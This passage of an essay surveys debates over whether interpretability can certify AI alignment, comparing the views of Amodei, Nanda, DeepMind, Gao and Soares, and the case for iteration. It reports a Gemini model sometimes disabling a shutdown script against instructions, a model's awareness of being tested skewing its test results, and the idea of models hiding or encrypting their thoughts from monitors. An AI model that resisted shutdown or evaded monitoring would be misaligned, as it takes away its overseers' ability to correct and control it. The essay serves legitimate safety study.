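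The proposal would make it harder to approve a model based on a document that nobody has understood, but it can't supply missing facts. An executive could understand that the miss rate of an alignment assessment is unknown, pass every test, and be no closer to knowing whether the model is aligned. Barrett and colleagues see some value even in that, because knowing that one can't understand a very advanced system is useful when deciding whether to deploy it.

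### Amodei's brain scan

Amodei's long-run aim is a "brain scan" for AI models, a checkup that would very probably find a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. He doesn't ask for a complete explanation of the model. He thinks interpretability has a special role because a model's outward behaviour can't reliably reveal deceit. A model's answer to whether it is deceptive may be informative, but nobody should rely on it.

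He also thinks a scan would help settle the polarised argument over whether models will develop a desire for power. Some people find the theoretical reasons to expect this convincing, and others find them laughable. If developers could detect such thoughts in a model, they would have stronger evidence than theory provides.

He said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A sophisticated and reliable scan of very advanced models would take longer, and he would bet strongly on it arriving within 5–10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it does, the scan would come three to nine years too late. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could spend on interpretability,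 but that would close only some of the gap.

As of December 2026, published results are well short of the 2027 goal. On AuditBench, an AI auditor with the best activation-reading tool failed in more than half of its runs. In October, Anthropic retired a more modest goal for interpretability. This doesn't rule out success in 2027, and Anthropic's private tools may be better than the published ones.

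It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the goal, because Amodei didn't define "reliably" or "most". If "most" means more than half, catching five independent planted flaws in a row would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a method meets it, since a method that catches only half of such flaws would do this about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). A certifier would also want to know what sort of flaws the method misses.

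Amodei compares scanning a model to medicine, where a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. But unlike a tumour, a model might learn what the scans detect if the developer uses them to guide its training.

### Nanda's portfolio

Neel Nanda used to think interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In 2025, writing in a personal capacity, he called the usual argument for it an isolated demand for rigour, because people see clearly how a deceptive model could fool behavioural tests but don't examine interpretability as critically. Its best tools would make errors even if no model tried to hide anything. He thinks it is implausible that anyone could be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that the idea of fully understanding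 a model "hasn't really panned out".

He would accept a much more modest standard. Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarises it as picking up 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time, provided developers use other techniques to fill the gaps.

Whether that is good depends on where the gaps are. Suppose a tool can never detect one concept in ten, and detects each of the others on 90% of the occasions when the model uses it. The chance of detecting a given dangerous concept on a single occasion is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If the model uses the concept on ten separate occasions, the chance rises to almost 90%. It can't exceed 90% however often the model uses the concept, because the concept may be one the tool can't detect. To reach Nanda's 99.9%, the developer's other methods would have to catch 99% of what the tool missed.

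He therefore wants a portfolio of methods. Interpretability that isn't very reliable can still help if it fails in different cases from behavioural tests. He doubts that any portfolio would be highly reliable against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In that case, he says, people can choose not to build it, use less powerful AI to find better methods, or deploy it anyway and take the risk.

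Many people who favour more ambitious research agree with him about present tools. But they reply that a portfolio of imperfect signals can provide only limited assurance, because models may come to evade any signal that developers rely on. A commenter on one defence of ambitious interpretability thought that even this understated the problem, because a sufficiently capable model might encrypt its thoughts. All the developer's methods could then fail together.

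### Google DeepMind and useful partial understanding

Nanda's team has accordingly put specific safety problems ahead of complete understanding, as Nanda (2025) explained in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives the reasons. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations. It later wasn't sure what it had learned from improving that score. It learned more from practical tests. For example, the researchers had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

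Some researchers now choose a practical task that stands in for the real goal, and try the simplest methods first. In their best example, Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, which raised the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing alignment tests from 0% to about 8%. Anthropic derived the direction it used from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. This showed that the model's test results were misleading without requiring a full explanation of the model.

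In another case, the researchers didn't need to examine the model's internals. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down partway through. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that what looked like self-preservation was confusion, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

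Google DeepMind still considers complete reverse-engineering one of several approaches worth pursuing, but thinks it is far out of reach. Dictionaries have errors that show no sign of going away. Models increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and software tools, which makes the computation much more complicated. When researchers switch off one component of a network, others may also compensate, making that component look less important than it was.

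On this view, there is a series of tasks on which methods work or don't, and no endpoint to name. A certifier could use the results, though each would support only a narrow claim. For example, the Sonnet 4.5 experiment showed that one set of test results was too favourable, but not that 8% was the true figure.

One of the two main objections, from *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, is that methods for reading a model's internals take a lot of resources, and researchers who compare them with less demanding methods on practical tasks will keep whichever performs best, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. The other, from a commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is that the most important breakthroughs rarely have a practical purpose that anyone can foresee. Newton, for example, couldn't have predicted how mechanics would change the world. Google DeepMind answers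 that it wants results within about ten years, and that most long-term progress consists of shorter steps that researchers can test. It accepts that its argument is weaker for anyone confident that very powerful AI is a long way off.

### Gao's case for full understanding

A few days later, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, argued the opposite in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and a programmer can spend days building up a misleading picture. A proper debugger shows the program's internal state, which often reveals at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong.

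He also argues that the AI systems that matter most will probably be very different from current ones. A developer who knows only that an alignment method has worked so far may find out too late that it has stopped working. Knowing why it works would give the developer some idea of when it will stop.

Gao admits that there is no watertight definition of full understanding. He doesn't think this matters yet, because every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. AI companies have also made rapid progress towards general intelligence without agreeing on what it is. Researchers can work towards passing increasingly strict tests. One would replace a model's activations with ones simulated from written explanations and check that the model performs as well as before. Another would apply causal scrubbing, or a better method, and check that performance doesn't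 drop.

In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model works out which of two people a sentence is about to name. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's group can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, it has done this only in new models that it trains with very few connections to make them easier to read, not in an existing model. Gao next aims to build a fully readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. He accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

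Goodfire is more confident in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. The company believes it can engineer frontier systems that people understand, although it has a commercial interest in that being true.

The most serious objection to Gao's proposal, raised by a commenter, is that a model contains more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Gao might reply that a person only has to be able to answer any particular question, given enough time. But to be sure of the answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which again requires all of the detail. The commenter couldn't see how Gao's approach would differ from the pragmatic one if he accepted answers that were only well supported. The commenter still wanted the work to continue, and thought it more likely than most other work to apply to very different AI systems.

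Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might find an explanation for each small region of the data but none that holds for the whole model. A certifier could probably use these separate explanations if someone could show that the regions covered every input the model would receive in use.

### Soares on readable parts

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superhuman AI, doubts all of these approaches. He imagines someone about to launch an AI powerful enough to change the course of history, and asks why they think it will go well. He wants a good reason to be at least 50% confident, not proof.

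Soares argues that people couldn't check the system's whole plan, because a real plan would have too many branches. If it begins with building a laboratory, running experiments and deciding what to do next, anyone who approves it is trusting the system's future thinking. He also objects to relying on the system's success at many similar tasks, because he can't think of a safe rehearsal for an action on that scale, and a capable system would be able to tell the rehearsals from the real thing.

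Developers might also say that they understand how the system thinks. Soares considers this the least hopeless answer, but he doubts that developers will understand minds that they train rather than design. He also doubts that a system can be trusted just because each part of its reasoning is readable, and he asks why short steps that all look human couldn't add up to a plan for killing everyone. Similarly, someone could check each reaction in a long chemical process, find nothing unusual, and still not know whether the product was a medicine or a poison.

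An explanation that covered the whole process and its purpose would answer this objection, so Soares's doubt counts more against lists of features than against the kind of understanding Gao wants. His argument also assumes, as he acknowledges, that an early system could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, giving people only one chance. He has trouble picturing a slower transition and has invited others to describe one.

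### Correcting mistakes instead of certifying

A growing number of researchers expect a slower transition. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough to keep AI under control. He thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. He also thinks no single model will be able to take over, because new models are expensive to build and only somewhat better than the last ones. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, says that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. A month after Garriga-Alonso left, David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

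If they are right, a developer can do without a permanent certificate as long as it notices problems soon enough to fix them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that waiting for complete understanding would delay the benefits of AI and deprive researchers of information from real use. It proposes generally letting developers deploy their models once they meet "rigorously defined pragmatic thresholds", with exceptions for high-stakes uses. But someone would still have to set those thresholds and decide which uses were exceptions, so the question of tolerance remains.

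Iteration works only while mistakes can be repaired. Suppose a developer releases 30 models, each with a 5% chance of a serious alignment failure. If one failure in 100 is irreparable, the chance of at least one irreparable failure is about 1.5%. If the models are more capable, so that one failure in five is irreparable, the chance rises to about 26%, even though each model is no more likely to fail.

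Leike says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because current models aren't really superhuman. Hubinger agrees that overseeing systems smarter than people is the crucial problem and that nobody has tested it yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many current methods to break down once systems are that capable. Dalrymple's lower estimate of the chance of extinction is still 1 in 20. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. He thinks they won't do this without regulation.

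Developers also have to notice their mistakes, and the record from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic changed its practices after its models broke into real computer systems, but it had already known about the tendencies behind those incidents.

### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about what will happen, so evidence could resolve some of it.

Researchers don't yet know whether explanations of large models can become much more accurate. Google DeepMind sees no sign that the errors in dictionaries will disappear, while Gao sees circuits getting far simpler. They can both be right, because Gao's circuits come from models that his group trained to be simple. A readable GPT-1 that passed strict tests would strengthen his case, especially if the same methods then worked on a model that nobody had designed to be readable. If several more years pass without a readable GPT-1 that passes those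 tests, Google DeepMind's view will be stronger.

Another question is whether a model's internals stay informative when its behaviour is misleading. Amodei's and Nanda's approaches both depend on this, though Nanda's needs it to hold only some of the time. If capable models learn to hide their thoughts from every tool at once, Amodei's scan and Nanda's portfolio would both fail. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns of an arms race "with no clear endpoint", in which better tools lead to models that are harder to read. Researchers can test for this by training models under varying pressure from one set of tools, then examining them with another set.

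The case for iteration depends on how quickly AI systems go from making mistakes that people can repair to making ones they can't. If the change is gradual, developers should see failures become steadily more serious and have time to tighten their standards. If it is sudden, developers can't infer much about the next model from a long record of recoverable failures, and they need good evidence about that model before they deploy it.

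Finally, researchers are planning for different timescales. One defender of ambitious work counts a research programme as promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Google DeepMind takes seriously the possibility that powerful AI will arrive within 2–5 years, so it prefers work that would be useful by then. AI systems might do ten years' worth of interpretability research in much less time, though Nanda says he can't predict what they would find. People would then have to decide whether to trust explanations written by systems that would themselves be among the first to need certifying.
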